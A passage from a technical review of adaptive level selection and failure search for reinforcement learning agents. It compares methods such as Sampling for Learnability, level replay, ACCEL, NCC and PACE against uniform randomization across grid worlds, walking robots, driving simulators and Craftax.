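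Fresh runs leave a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.5 on 100 of the 10,000 levels and 0.9 on the rest. After ten runs on each level, only about 66 of the 100 weak levels land in the worst 1%, and the other 34 are ordinary levels where the agent was unlucky. Fresh runs on these selected levels would give a success rate of about 0.64, although the true rate on the worst 1% is 0.50. This bias pulls every method's score toward its average, so it probably understates the gaps between methods on the very worst levels.

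### Where the gain appeared

Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the training algorithm for uniform randomization, then reused those settings for every method and changed only the ones that control selection. The budget rule varied by domain. Sampling for Learnability alternates between scoring random levels and training on the ones it keeps. The step counts below follow from the settings in their appendix.

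| Domain | Training runs per method | Scoring steps per cycle | Training steps per cycle | Share spent on scoring | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | 10 million | 6.6 million | 60% | Matched computing time |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | 10 million | 6.6 million | 60% | Same number of updates |
| Minigrid | 10 | 50 million | 6.6 million | 88% | Same number of updates |
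| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | 203 million | 134 million | 60% | Computing time matched to level replay |

With one robot, the methods did not differ on average but did on the worst levels, where Sampling for Learnability was ahead over a wide range of α. Judging by the table of stored levels, the average barely moved because the agent soon solves the typical random level almost every time, which leaves little room for better training to raise it.

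In the four-robot version, level replay and ACCEL failed to beat uniform randomization. Sampling for Learnability beat every other method, both on hand-designed maps and on 100 random ones, so here the gain did show up in average performance. It also used more computing time, with each run taking a little over 25 hours, compared with about 18 for ACCEL on the same model of graphics card. The researchers had tuned the selection settings only for one robot, which may have hurt the older methods with four.

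On Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, and Sampling for Learnability led on the worst random ones. That lead depended on difficulty, since the methods performed very similarly when the researchers tested the agents on mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60. In one-robot JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability still led after the researchers halved the maximum obstacle density, perhaps because steering past even a few obstacles is hard for that robot.

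XLand-Minigrid adds rules to the grid world, and each task combines rules and goals differently. The tasks come from a prepared database of three million, so the researchers left out ACCEL, which can't edit them. Sampling for Learnability beat both uniform randomization and level replay on the worst tasks and on average return.

### Perfect regret

If the older scores fail because they estimate regret badly, a method that uses exact regret should do well. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in one-robot JaxNav by modifying their own procedure, Sampling for Learnability, to draw only solvable levels and to score them by failure rate, 1 − p, instead of learnability. The failure rate is close to regret here because the best possible success rate on a solvable level is 1. This version was the only method to match the original on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones.

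It's a little surprising that selecting levels by regret worked, because regret is highest on levels the agent always fails, and learnability gives those a score of zero. One possible reason is that JaxNav gives the robot a small reward for each step toward the goal, so it can still learn from a failed attempt. In that case hard levels are more useful for training than p(1 − p) implies, as they are in the model where Tzannetos and colleagues let an agent learn from failures.

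The same score performs badly when unsolvable levels are allowed, because those levels go to the top of the ranking and stay there. In JaxNav, the method keeps 100 of 5,000 random levels and trains only on those. If 2% of the random levels were unsolvable, they could fill all 100 places, and the robot would practice only on maps with no route to the goal.

A path-finding program can check a map for a route in advance, but the trip agent has no equivalent check. Ranking its 120 faults by failure rate would require someone to first establish which ones an agent can survive, for instance by writing a recovery procedure for each, while ranking them by learnability would not.

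Other experiments with the shape of the score gave inconsistent results. Rutherford and colleagues moved the peak of learnability away from p = 0.5 and found that 0.6 did best in JaxNav, while 0.99 did poorly. A score that favors levels with low success rates, except those at exactly zero, did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled on XLand-Minigrid. A score that favors high success rates did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to learnability on XLand-Minigrid. Of these scores, only learnability, p(1 − p), did well in both.

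### Did the gain need all those rollouts?

In one-robot JaxNav, Sampling for Learnability used about 2.4 times as many environment steps as uniform randomization, even after the researchers cut its training by 6% to match computing time. They report no run that gave uniform randomization the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether selection is worthwhile when rollouts take a lot of computing time.

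The learnability figures suggest that better selection scores could restore the advantage. If those figures apply to JaxNav, 40% of the steps train the agent on levels with an average learnability of 0.22. That gives 0.088 per step, about nine times the 0.01 of uniform randomization. But this gain in useful practice left the average success rate almost unchanged, so the break-even rule is a poor guide to final scores when the agent already solves most levels.

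Rutherford and colleagues name the rollouts their method requires as a key limitation, along with its restriction to deterministic pass-or-fail tasks. They also warn that drawing levels at random may be useless when the space is vast and valid levels are rare.

The study also lacks a control that samples from a fixed distribution of easier or solvable levels. Learnability selects levels of intermediate difficulty, and it might help simply because they are easier or more often solvable than random ones. In JaxNav the selected levels were considerably more solvable than random ones, and in XLand-Minigrid the selected tasks had well below the average number of rules throughout training. A fixed distribution that left out unsolvable maps, or favored tasks with few rules, might have captured some of the same benefit without any scoring runs. For the stored levels in the first table, removing unsolvable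 ones could account for only a small part of the difference. Random levels had a mean success rate of 0.69, so at most 31% of them were unsolvable. Removing those could raise average learnability by a factor of at most 1.45, while selection raised it by a factor of about 22.

### Optimizing the distribution of levels

Other studies quickly adopted learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, for example, did so because of these findings. This adoption shows that the diagnosis was persuasive, but independent support has to come from studies that repeat the comparison with a uniform arm.

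Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, did so on Minigrid, XLand-Minigrid and a third, longer game, with ten runs per method. They left out one-robot JaxNav because its results were already close to saturated. Their own method, NCC, also changes how a score turns into a choice of levels. It stores 4,000 levels and gives each a probability. In every round it scores the stored levels, usually replaces the weakest with better new ones, trains the agent on a sample drawn by those probabilities, and shifts probability toward the levels with high scores. It chooses the probabilities y to increase

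Σ yᵢsᵢ + αH(y)

where sᵢ is the score of level i and H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal. The weight α here has nothing to do with the α of the worst-case measure. For fixed scores, the best probability for each level is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α).

With learnability as the score and α = 0.05, the trip agent would get the server error in 93% of its rollouts and the other four faults in the remaining 7%. At α = 0.25, the server error's share would fall to 37%, and the two faults the agent never survives would each get 14%. As α grows further, the scores matter less and the method approaches uniform randomization.

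Monette and colleagues prove that a simplified version reaches a policy that small adjustments can no longer improve against the level chooser's best response. Unlike earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't assume that training reaches an equilibrium. But the proof needs α above zero, a fixed set of levels, and a score that directly opposes the agent's return, as regret does but learnability does not. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the largest practical gain, which came on XLand-Minigrid with learnability as the score and α set to zero.

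On Minigrid, where the researchers could compute exact regret, NCC with regret strongly outperformed every other method on the worst solvable mazes. This supports, in a second domain, Rutherford and colleagues' result with perfect regret. On XLand-Minigrid, NCC had a considerably higher solve rate than earlier methods, but only when it used learnability.

The computing times make the gain over uniform randomization harder to judge:

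| XLand-Minigrid, Monette and colleagues | Time per run | Relative to uniform randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 2 h 42 min | 1.0 |
| Level replay | 2 h 48 min | 1.0 |
| NCC with learnability | 3 h 32 min | 1.3 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 9 h 17 min | 3.4 |

NCC seems to use the score much more efficiently than the original method, at least on this domain. But the training settings differed between arms. On Minigrid, NCC used four times the learning rate of uniform randomization, so it's uncertain whether the scores account for the whole difference.

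Monette and colleagues also extended learnability beyond pass-or-fail tasks. Their score multiplies the standard deviation of the returns on a level by a bell-shaped weight that is highest when the level's average return is near the average over all stored levels. They added the weight because, in several domains, the levels where agents did very poorly also had highly variable returns. The extended score still assumes a deterministic environment. The booking service that recovers half the time by luck would keep its high standard deviation, and the trip agent would keep practicing on it.

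### Scoring by the size of the update

*PACE*, whose maze results led its comparison, tries to measure learning itself. It runs the agent on a new level, makes a trial update to a copy of its parameters, and scores the level by

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / η

where θ stands for the agent's parameters and η for the size of the training step. The justification is a short calculation. If the update follows the gradient g of the agent's objective, the parameters move by ηg, and a first-order approximation puts the improvement at g · ηg, or η‖g‖². The squared movement divided by η is the same quantity.

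In practice the agent estimates g from a few rollouts, and noise in that estimate also changes the parameters. On average, the squared length of a noisy gradient equals the squared length of the true one plus the variance of the noise. A level where the outcome depends on luck can therefore get a high score even if the agent has nothing left to learn there. The comparison included uniform selection but not selection by learnability, so it doesn't test whether this score works better than counting successes.

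### Was it the easy start?

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the control that the earlier studies lacked. They trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk on uneven ground with 14 methods, five runs each. Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, describe each level, and a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 scales them all toward their values for flat ground. Every method had the same number of environment steps, including those used for scoring, but the second agent's steps in the PAIRED methods did not count toward the total.

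Three of the study's arms draw levels at random from a fixed distribution. The first uses the full range of terrain, the second uses only levels at a tenth of full difficulty, and the third picks a random difficulty for each level. Two others replay stored levels drawn from the full range, one ranking them by positive value loss and the other by learnability. The table gives success rates in percent, first on random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, then on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

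| Robot | Uniform, full range | Uniform, easy | Uniform, mixed difficulty | Replay, positive value loss | Replay, learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5 / 52.5 | 90.2 / 55.4 | 89.9 / 58.5 | 86.9 / 55.1 | 86.3 / 55.9 |
| Go1 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 45.1 / 40.5 |
| Go2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 22.0 / 24.8 |
| Barkour | 20.9 / 22.3 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 31.1 / 45.2 |
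| Spot | 14.9 / 9.9 | 14.1 / 8.0 | 16.2 / 11.8 | 14.3 / 10.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |

Learnability has a higher average than uniform randomization over the full range in all ten comparisons, by 2 to 23 points. The differences on Go2 are within the noise, because the robot never learned to walk in some runs. The gain over full-range uniform randomization therefore held on new tasks, and it held after counting the scoring steps, which Rutherford and colleagues had not counted.

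Most of that gain disappears against a better fixed distribution. Mixed difficulty needs no scores or buffer, yet on random levels it beat learnability on four of the five robots, by 16 points on Go1. On the structured terrain it was clearly ahead on W01-TEK and clearly behind on Barkour and Spot, with no reliable difference on the other two. Full-range levels are probably too hard to be good practice for these robots, since no method solved more than 5% of them on Go2, Barkour or Spot. When levels are that hard, any method that shifts training toward easier ground should help, whether or not it uses the agent's performance to choose levels.

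Someone still has to find the better distribution. Easy levels did very well on Barkour's random terrain but poorly on its structured terrain, where selecting by learnability scored 17 points higher. A trainer who chose easy levels based on the random-terrain result would have made the wrong choice for structured terrain.

Learnability's own advantage over positive value loss was also inconsistent. With the same replay buffer, learnability did better on structured terrain on all five robots, but only its leads on Barkour and Spot were large compared with the variation between runs. With the same version of ACCEL, it did better on random levels on three robots but seven points worse on W01-TEK, and it did worse on structured terrain on four robots. These results support learnability much less strongly than the score swaps in JaxNav and Minigrid did.

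The gain also was not concentrated on the worst levels, as it had been in JaxNav. On the worst quarter of random levels, learnability led full-range uniform randomization by 12.5 points on Go1 and 6 on Barkour, compared with an average lead of about 10 points on both. On W01-TEK, agents trained by uniform randomization did no worse on their apparent worst quarter of levels than on all levels. Past failures were evidently almost useless for predicting which levels that robot would fail next, so a selector had little basis for choosing among them.

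These results are better evidence about the learnability score than about the Sampling for Learnability method. Gilewicz and colleagues put the score into a replay buffer that uses only a fifth to a quarter of its steps for scoring. On Go1, their settings imply that about 21,000 random levels are scored over a whole run for a buffer of 4,000, so roughly one in five is kept, whereas the original method keeps one in 50 in JaxNav. A more selective search might find better levels, but it would also use more of the budget.

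## Does adaptive selection pay when failures are rare or the fault space is large?

Gilewicz and colleagues' walking robots failed so often that finding their weak spots would not require adaptive search. The break-even rule predicts the largest gains when a random draw almost never finds a useful fault. The strongest evidence for such cases comes from testing finished agents, and the evidence from training is more limited.

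### Finding rare failures

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents that drive a simulated car or control a simulated humanoid body. Random testing could miss an agent's failures entirely, and sometimes even as much computation as the training had used was not enough. Their search relies on weaker versions of the same agent from earlier in training, which fail much more often:

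1. Collect the earlier versions' runs, with the starting conditions of each run and whether it failed.
2. Train a model to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.
3. Draw many random starting conditions and rank them by predicted risk, without running the agent.
4. Run the final agent on the riskiest one, and repeat until it fails.

In the median case, adaptive selection needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing to find a failure on one task and 3,100 times fewer on the other. Any search needs at least one run, so the second ratio is possible only if the agent fails on at most about 1 in 3,100 starting conditions.

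Picking the riskiest of n random draws can raise the chance of a failure at most n-fold, so savings this large require ranking thousands of candidates for each run. That is practical because a prediction takes far less computation than a rollout. For the trip agent, such a model could rank all 7,140 pairs of faults before the agent ran. If the developer kept the agent's training logs, no extra data has to be collected to train the model, but a tester who receives only the finished agent doesn't have those logs.

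Uesato and colleagues also get an unbiased failure rate from the skewed search by weighting each run. If uniform randomization gives a fault a 1/120 chance and the search gives it 1/4, a failure on that fault counts as 1/30 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased only if the search has some chance of selecting every fault that can cause a failure.

The method's weakness is its assumption that the final agent fails where earlier versions did. Suppose the trip agent learns late in training to reuse flight prices it has already looked up, and now fails when a price changes. No earlier version made that mistake, so the model would rank price-change faults low.

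Searches of this kind can also find failures that a good average score hides. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* searched for 3D maze layouts that caused agents with human-level average performance to do badly. The agents failed to find the goal even in some simple mazes.

### Searching for car crashes

Adaptive search suits the testing of self-driving software because one simulated drive can take several minutes, but in many of these experiments failures aren't rare. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites an earlier tool that found about 50 failures in 1,000 simulations. At that rate, no search could cut the number of simulations per failure by more than a factor of 20.

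Their own tool, Foresee, starts from drives that ended safely and looks for near misses, moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian almost crossed the car's path. It reruns a short segment around each one with a different model of the other vehicle or a change to its steering. The baseline assessed risk at random. Foresee found 2.3 times as many failures, 2.5 times as fast.

A random baseline can also mislead if the experimenters handicap it. MORLOT, a search published in 2023, uses reinforcement learning to steer another car, a pedestrian and the weather until a self-driving system breaks one of six requirements. Its creators reported that it beat random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a setting in the published code that made the random baseline detect collisions from the computed distance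 between objects instead of from the simulator's sensors. The distance often stayed just above zero when the sensors registered a crash. They ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, four hours per run, and counted the average number of violations:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, collisions from sensors | Random, collisions from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
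| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing did as well as MORLOT when collisions were measured properly. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the search around a single objective and a neural network that could handle continuous quantities such as distance and speed. That version significantly outperformed random testing, which supports the general idea behind MORLOT, though not the original result for MORLOT itself.

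Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five adaptive testing methods with random testing under the same settings. They deliberately chose agents with fairly low failure rates, estimated from 1,000 random configurations each.

| Environment | Inputs the tester varied | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, driving a weak car up a hill | 1 | 1.1% |
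| BipedalWalker, walking on rough ground | 15 | 1.6% |
| CARLA, driving in a simulated city | 63 | 7.2% |

Random testing beat many of the published methods on the simpler tasks, and guidance mattered more on the complex ones. Failures were rarest in MountainCar and most common in CARLA, so the size of the space seems to have mattered more than rarity. Three environments are too few to confirm this, and none has failures as rare as those Uesato and colleagues searched for. At a failure rate of 1.1%, random testing finds a failure in about 91 runs on average, so adaptive selection can save little when each run takes little compute.

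### Do more failures make a better agent?

Finding more failures may not be worth much, even to a tester. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way a car could hit someone at a crosswalk. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reported that this approach tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search's reward widened the range of failures it found.

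To exclude unavoidable failures, Kang and colleagues instead accept a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds on the same configuration. When failures are rare, this check adds little computation because the second agent runs only when the first one fails. But it discards any survivable fault that defeats both agents.

Repeated failures are harder to detect from a total count. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), a new search tool and an older one, AV-Fuzzer, found similar numbers of collisions in 1,600 search steps, but the new tool found 11 types of collision on average and AV-Fuzzer found 5. These figures don't measure how random testing would have done.

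Variety seems to matter for training too. When Kang and colleagues used the crashes to repair the agents, most methods improved robustness, and those built to find diverse crashes gave the largest gains. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they were less varied. The number of failures a method finds is therefore an unreliable guide to how good its training data will be. All the driving searches above, and Uesato and colleagues' 3,100-fold saving, are evidence only about finding failures.

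### Training when the hard levels are rare

The best test of rarity in training comes from Mead and colleagues, who added a key and a locked door to the maze game. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. In a very small share, the door blocks the only route, and the agent must fetch the key first. Picking up the key earns no reward, so an agent that rarely meets such mazes gains little reward by learning to use it. All the test mazes required the key.

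Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation, led on their plain mazes. It fills in each square only when the square comes into the agent's view. They also proposed a new score, which compares the agent's result with the highest return it predicted along the way. If the agent's predicted return rises to 0.7 when it sees the goal and it then fails, the gap of 0.7 suggests it could have done better. A level the agent has never solved scores zero.

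The table shows average solve rates over eight test mazes and eight training runs. The key mazes and the plain mazes are different test sets.

| Method | Plain, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | not run | not run |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | not run | not run |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | not run | not run |
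| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | not run | not run |
| Level replay, new score | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL, new score | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Dynamic Environment Generation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When hard levels are rare, adaptive selection can gain more over uniform randomization, but a bad score also does more harm. Adding the key to 13-by-13 mazes raised the generator's lead over uniform randomization from 20 points to 41, and the lead of level replay with the new score from 16 to 32. The break-even rule predicts such increases when useful levels become rarer. But level replay with the older score fell 23 points behind uniform randomization, and with positive value loss it solved only 3% of the key mazes.

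In the larger mazes, the agents trained for half as many updates and at a lower learning rate, so the drop from 13 to 17 squares may not be due to maze size alone. The 17- and 21-square runs used the same settings and test mazes. Between those sizes, the generator held steady, while level replay lost 34 points and ACCEL lost 26. At 21 squares, the generator leads level replay by about six standard errors.

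Mead and colleagues didn't run uniform randomization on the larger mazes, so their results don't show whether the advantage over it grows with the fault space. They show only that a generator outperforms replay. Comparing at equal numbers of updates also favors the generator, because its runs on the 13-by-13 key mazes took nearly four times as long as level replay's. A 3-point lead over ACCEL at that size doesn't justify the generator's longer training time. At 21 squares the extra time is probably worthwhile, though nobody has tested level replay with four times as much training.

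Uniform randomization lost by the widest margin in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. It solved none of the 20 test levels, while ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo solved 51% on average and the generator solved 49%. Random levels had between 1 and 10 boxes, and a single unreachable box makes a level impossible, so the agent learned nothing from most of them. The experiment again lacked a comparison with a better fixed distribution. Random levels with one or two boxes would have been solvable much more often, and might have closed part of the gap without any adaptive selection.

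### Why filtering and generating both struggle

Level replay and Sampling for Learnability choose which randomly drawn levels to practice on, so they reduce the practice needed but not the number of draws needed to find useful levels. Monette and colleagues keep replacing stored levels because a buffer filled only once from a space of mostly irrelevant levels would stay mostly irrelevant.

Suppose the trip agent survives one of the 7,140 pairs of faults half the time and all the others 99% of the time, and that it needs 20 practice runs on the weak pair. Uniform randomization takes about 142,800 rollouts to provide those runs. A filter that reruns every failing pair four times takes about 14,300 random rollouts before it first sees the weak pair fail, plus about 600 reruns and the 20 practice runs. This is almost a tenfold saving, but random draws still make up 96% of the filter's rollouts.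 With one weak triple among 280,840, the filter would need about 560,000 random rollouts before it first saw that triple fail.

A generator could avoid those draws by learning what kind of fault to build, but, like PAIRED's generator, it has difficulty working out which of its choices earned a single score. The ordinary maze generator in Mead and colleagues' experiments makes 60 choices per maze, and some of them affect squares that the agent never sees, which adds noise. Even with the new score, agents trained on its mazes did much worse than agents trained with uniform randomization, solving 34% of the plain test mazes and 8% of the key ones.

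When the generator builds the maze during play, each choice is scored on the agent's steps between that choice and the next, so feedback comes much closer to the decision that caused it. The same approach could suit the trip agent. A generator that plans all 20 steps in advance picks one of seven options at each step (six kinds of error or none), and its only feedback is whether the trip succeeded. A generator that decides at each tool call could be rewarded for what happens next, but it would need a running estimate of the agent's chance of success, which GRPO doesn't train.

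Mead and colleagues give a different reason for PAIRED's extremely poor results on the key mazes. Its second agent trains on the same levels as the first, so it is unlikely to have learned to use the key either.

### What structure does a search need?

Every large saving in this section comes from some regularity in where failures lie, and the pairs of faults show how much each kind of regularity saves. Suppose the trip agent fails whenever a timeout is followed by a garbled reply on the next call. There are 19 such pairs. A random search finds its first after about 376 runs but needs about 25,000 to find them all. Once it has one pair, a method that moves both faults along together finds the other 18 in about 18 more runs. As with software inputs, the saving depends on how the method defines a neighbor. If it moves only one of the two faults by a step, both land on the same call or a gap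 opens between them, and the failure disappears.

Milder failures can guide the search even when only one pair of faults is fatal. Foresee uses near misses this way, and a trip that succeeds only after several wasted calls is also a near miss. If a tester runs each of the 120 single faults once and 12 cause near misses, testing the 66 pairs among those 12 brings the total to 186 runs. Trying all the pairs in random order would take about 3,600 runs on average. Searching from near misses fails if the two faults in the fatal pair are each harmless alone.

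In training, the number of faults per run can provide the same kind of path, much as ACCEL's edits in Sokoban could add or remove one box at a time. An agent that survives each fault 90% of the time, independently, survives two faults 81% of the time and seven faults 48% of the time, so a trainer can raise the count until the runs become informative. *DR2L* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) varies severity instead, for a simulated car on a highway. It widens the range of the other cars' starting speeds when the agent does well at the edge of the range, and narrows it by half a step when the agent does badly.

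Transfer between versions of an agent made the 3,100-fold saving possible, but it may not occur in other systems. On Gilewicz and colleagues' W01-TEK robot, past failures hardly predicted later ones even for the same agent. A developer can check for transfer before running a search by fitting the failure model to one saved version's logs and testing whether it ranks the next version's failures better than chance.

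## Does adaptive selection help more when tasks are long?

An agent may rarely encounter a fault planned late in a long task, even when the list of faults is short, because it has to get that far first. Suppose the trip agent makes a fatal mistake of its own on 5% of steps, even without injected faults. Then only about 13% of its runs get through 40 steps (0.95⁴⁰), and a fault planned for step 41 has no effect in the other 87%. Uniform randomization therefore gives the agent very little practice with late faults, which seems to favor adaptive selection. But late faults are also harder to score, and choosing a fault more often doesn't make the agent more likely to reach it in a given run.

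### Length in the break-even rule

A trip of 80 steps with the same six kinds of error at each step has 480 possible single faults. Uniform randomization draws each fault once in 480 runs on average. The agent meets a given fault at step 1 that often, but only 1.7% of runs with a fault at step 80 get that far, so it meets a given fault there about once in 27,600 runs. A selector could draw the late fault more often, but even if it put that fault into every run, the agent would meet it in only one run in 58. Starting each run from a saved state just before the fault would remove this limit, but it would also help uniform randomization. Many simulators allow this, but a live booking service usually doesn't.

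Scores based on whole-task success can also pick the wrong fault. Suppose an agent always survives one fault and survives another half the time, and each fault comes at the very end of a task, after 40 ordinary steps. The agent completes 13% of its runs with the first fault and 6% with the second. Learnability, p(1 − p), is then 0.11 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so the method would choose the fault the agent has already mastered over the more informative one. Telling the two faults apart by success rate, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 170 runs of each. A method that also records whether each run reached the fault does better, but it still needs about 125 runs to reach the fault 16 times.

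The table below applies the break-even rule to these numbers. It assumes that a method needs four runs that reach a fault to score it, ignores runs that don't, and scores the whole list once every 10,000 runs. It also assumes that the method then picks informative faults three times as often as random draws do, with the same split between early and late steps.

| Steps in the task | Chance of reaching a randomly placed fault | Runs needed to score every fault | Scoring share, s | Useful rollouts, relative to uniform randomization |
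|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 820 | 0.08 | 2.8 times |
| 40 | 44% | 3,100 | 0.31 | 2.1 times |
| 80 | 25% | 27,200 | Over 1 | None, because scoring exceeds the budget |

The chance of reaching a fault lowers the useful share of both methods equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. The share spent on scoring still matters, and it grows quickly with task length. A budget fixed in model calls makes this worse because fewer runs fit when each one is longer.

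The agent's reliability matters as much as the number of steps. If the agent completes each step 99% of the time, scoring all 480 faults of the 80-step trip takes about 2,900 runs and the gain returns to 2.1 times. A method could also pool results, for example by giving all timeouts after step 60 one shared score. This would save most of the scoring runs if those timeouts are alike.

### A survival game with nine floors

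In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested level replay and ACCEL on a game much longer than the mazes. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights down through nine floors, and can earn up to 226 points from 65 achievements. A successful run typically takes tens of thousands of steps. They trained ten agents per method, gave every method one billion environment steps, and tested the agents on 20 fixed levels from the ordinary level generator.

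Ordinary level replay performed best and was the only method that significantly beat uniform randomization. Robust replay and two versions of ACCEL did about as well as uniform randomization. One of those versions adds noise to the terrain generator's settings, and the other swaps only similar tiles, such as grass and trees. A third version of ACCEL, which swaps any two tiles, performed worst.

A selector has far fewer chances to respond to what the agent has learned when tasks are long. On mazes, replay methods have the agent play a level for one short rollout, which supplies both the training data and the level's score. In Craftax, one rollout would either delay updates for a long time or cover only a fragment of an episode. Matthews and colleagues therefore let the agent play each level for 64 stretches of 64 steps, updated it after each stretch, and computed the score from all 4,096 steps.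 With 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, a billion steps allow only about 240 rounds of choosing levels, while the maze benchmarks allow 30,000 rounds in a quarter as many steps.

Matthews and colleagues offer three explanations for how well uniform randomization did. One is that Craftax consistently generates good, solvable levels, so an agent loses nothing by training on random ones. In the break-even rule, f is then large and even a perfect selector can gain little. This fits the result that ordinary replay, which trains on random levels, beat robust replay, which doesn't. But it makes ordinary replay's lead over uniform randomization harder to explain. The two replay methods also differed in how often they drew stored levels, which was in half of rounds for ordinary replay and 80% for robust replay.

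They also point out that the 20 test levels came from the same generator as the random training levels, which favors uniform randomization. The ACCEL results are consistent with this. With unrestricted swaps, the agent collected diamonds on more than 30% of its practice levels but only 7% of ordinary ones, probably because the edits put resources near the starting point. The researchers didn't test the agents on a different kind of level, so this experiment can't show whether the ranking would change.

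The researchers attribute robust replay's result to its making fewer updates for the same number of steps. At a replay rate of 80%, it made about a fifth fewer updates than uniform randomization and still did slightly better. If the value of an update stays constant during training, each update on its chosen levels must have helped at least 1.25 times as much. That assumption is doubtful, because when the researchers trained an agent with memory for ten billion steps instead of one billion, its reward barely improved. If the same holds for the agents in the comparison, making a fifth fewer updates would have reduced robust replay's reward only slightly.

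All three explanations are limited by the fact that the agents hardly played the long part of the game. In the researchers' main runs, even the strongest agents made no appreciable progress on the second floor below the surface, and typical episodes lasted hundreds of steps. The ACCEL edits changed only the surface, so they could make the agent more likely to reach deeper floors but couldn't make those floors easier or harder. With swaps of similar tiles, the agent reached the second floor below the surface on 1% of practice levels and almost never on ordinary ones. Although Craftax is a long game, this experiment mostly compared ways of choosing levels for its opening.

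### A rerun in 2026 with a different ranking

*PACE* repeated the Craftax comparison with its own method, which scores a level by how far a trial update on it moves the agent's parameters. A new level enters a buffer of 1,000 if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring level there. The method replays stored levels in 70% of rounds and trains on new random levels in the other 30%. It picks stored levels by rank, as level replay does, but gives staleness a weight of 0.6, so score rank decides only 28% of all training draws and staleness decides 42%. Score also affects the staleness draws, because a level needs a high score to enter the buffer.

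On Craftax, the agent also trains on the new random levels, so scoring uses no extra environment steps, but each trial update requires an additional gradient calculation. The paper calls the overhead negligible, referring only to the subtraction of old parameters from new ones. Each Craftax run used one A100 graphics processor and each maze run used one RTX 5090, but the paper gives no running times to show how much the trial updates add.

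The researchers trained every method for 1.07 billion steps, with ten runs each, and again tested on 20 random levels. The 2024 column gives the ranking from Matthews and colleagues, who plotted the rewards but did not tabulate them.

| Method | Result in 2024 | Mean reward in 2026 | Levels, out of 20, where it beat uniform randomization in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | Behind level replay | 27.7 | Not applicable |
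| Level replay | First | 25.4 | 3 |
| Robust replay | About equal to uniform | 23.8 | 2 |
| ACCEL, noise edits | About equal to uniform | 22.7 | 0 |
| Parameter change | Not run | 31.2 | 18 |

Parameter-change selection led uniform randomization by 3.5 points, or 13%. The same ten agents play all 20 levels, so its wins on 18 of them are much weaker evidence than 18 independent wins would be. Allowing for that, the lead is at least 2.7 standard errors. The lead is somewhat surprising because the test levels, which the paper calls out-of-distribution, are new levels from the ordinary generator that uniform randomization trains on.

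The older adaptive methods all fell behind uniform randomization, including the one that had won in 2024. Level replay trailed by one to two standard errors at the most cautious estimate, while robust replay and ACCEL trailed by about three. Different scores may partly explain the change. Matthews and colleagues chose maximum Monte Carlo after also trying positive value loss. The 2026 baselines used positive value loss for robust replay and ACCEL, and the original prediction-error score for level replay. The discount factor also differed, at 0.995 instead of 0.99. If the ranking depends on such settings, it is weak support for any particular replay method.

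As on the mazes, tuning may have enlarged the lead of parameter-change selection, because the researchers used the 20 evaluation levels to choose among 210 combinations of buffer size, replay probability and temperature. The paper also reports conflicting averages for the middle half of results. The main text names robust replay as the strongest baseline, at 0.618, but the appendix gives it 0.409 and uniform randomization 0.603. The rewards on individual levels agree with the appendix.

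On mazes, where the same method led uniform randomization by 23 points, the paper also includes a test with longer attempts. Agents trained on 15-by-15 mazes had up to 3,000 steps to solve random 51-by-51 mazes, and those trained by parameter change solved 72%, well ahead of every other method. On a medium-sized maze of the same type with a 250-step limit, all five methods had solve rates between 30% and 37%. The short limit may have hidden differences in the agents' ability to find the goal.

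### How much other evidence is there?

Very few comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 use long tasks and include a uniform arm. Besides the Craftax rerun, Monette and colleagues included one longer game alongside their two grid worlds, and one of the walking robots that Gilewicz and colleagues tested had longer episodes than the others. None of these experiments varied task length while holding everything else fixed, which a direct answer would require.

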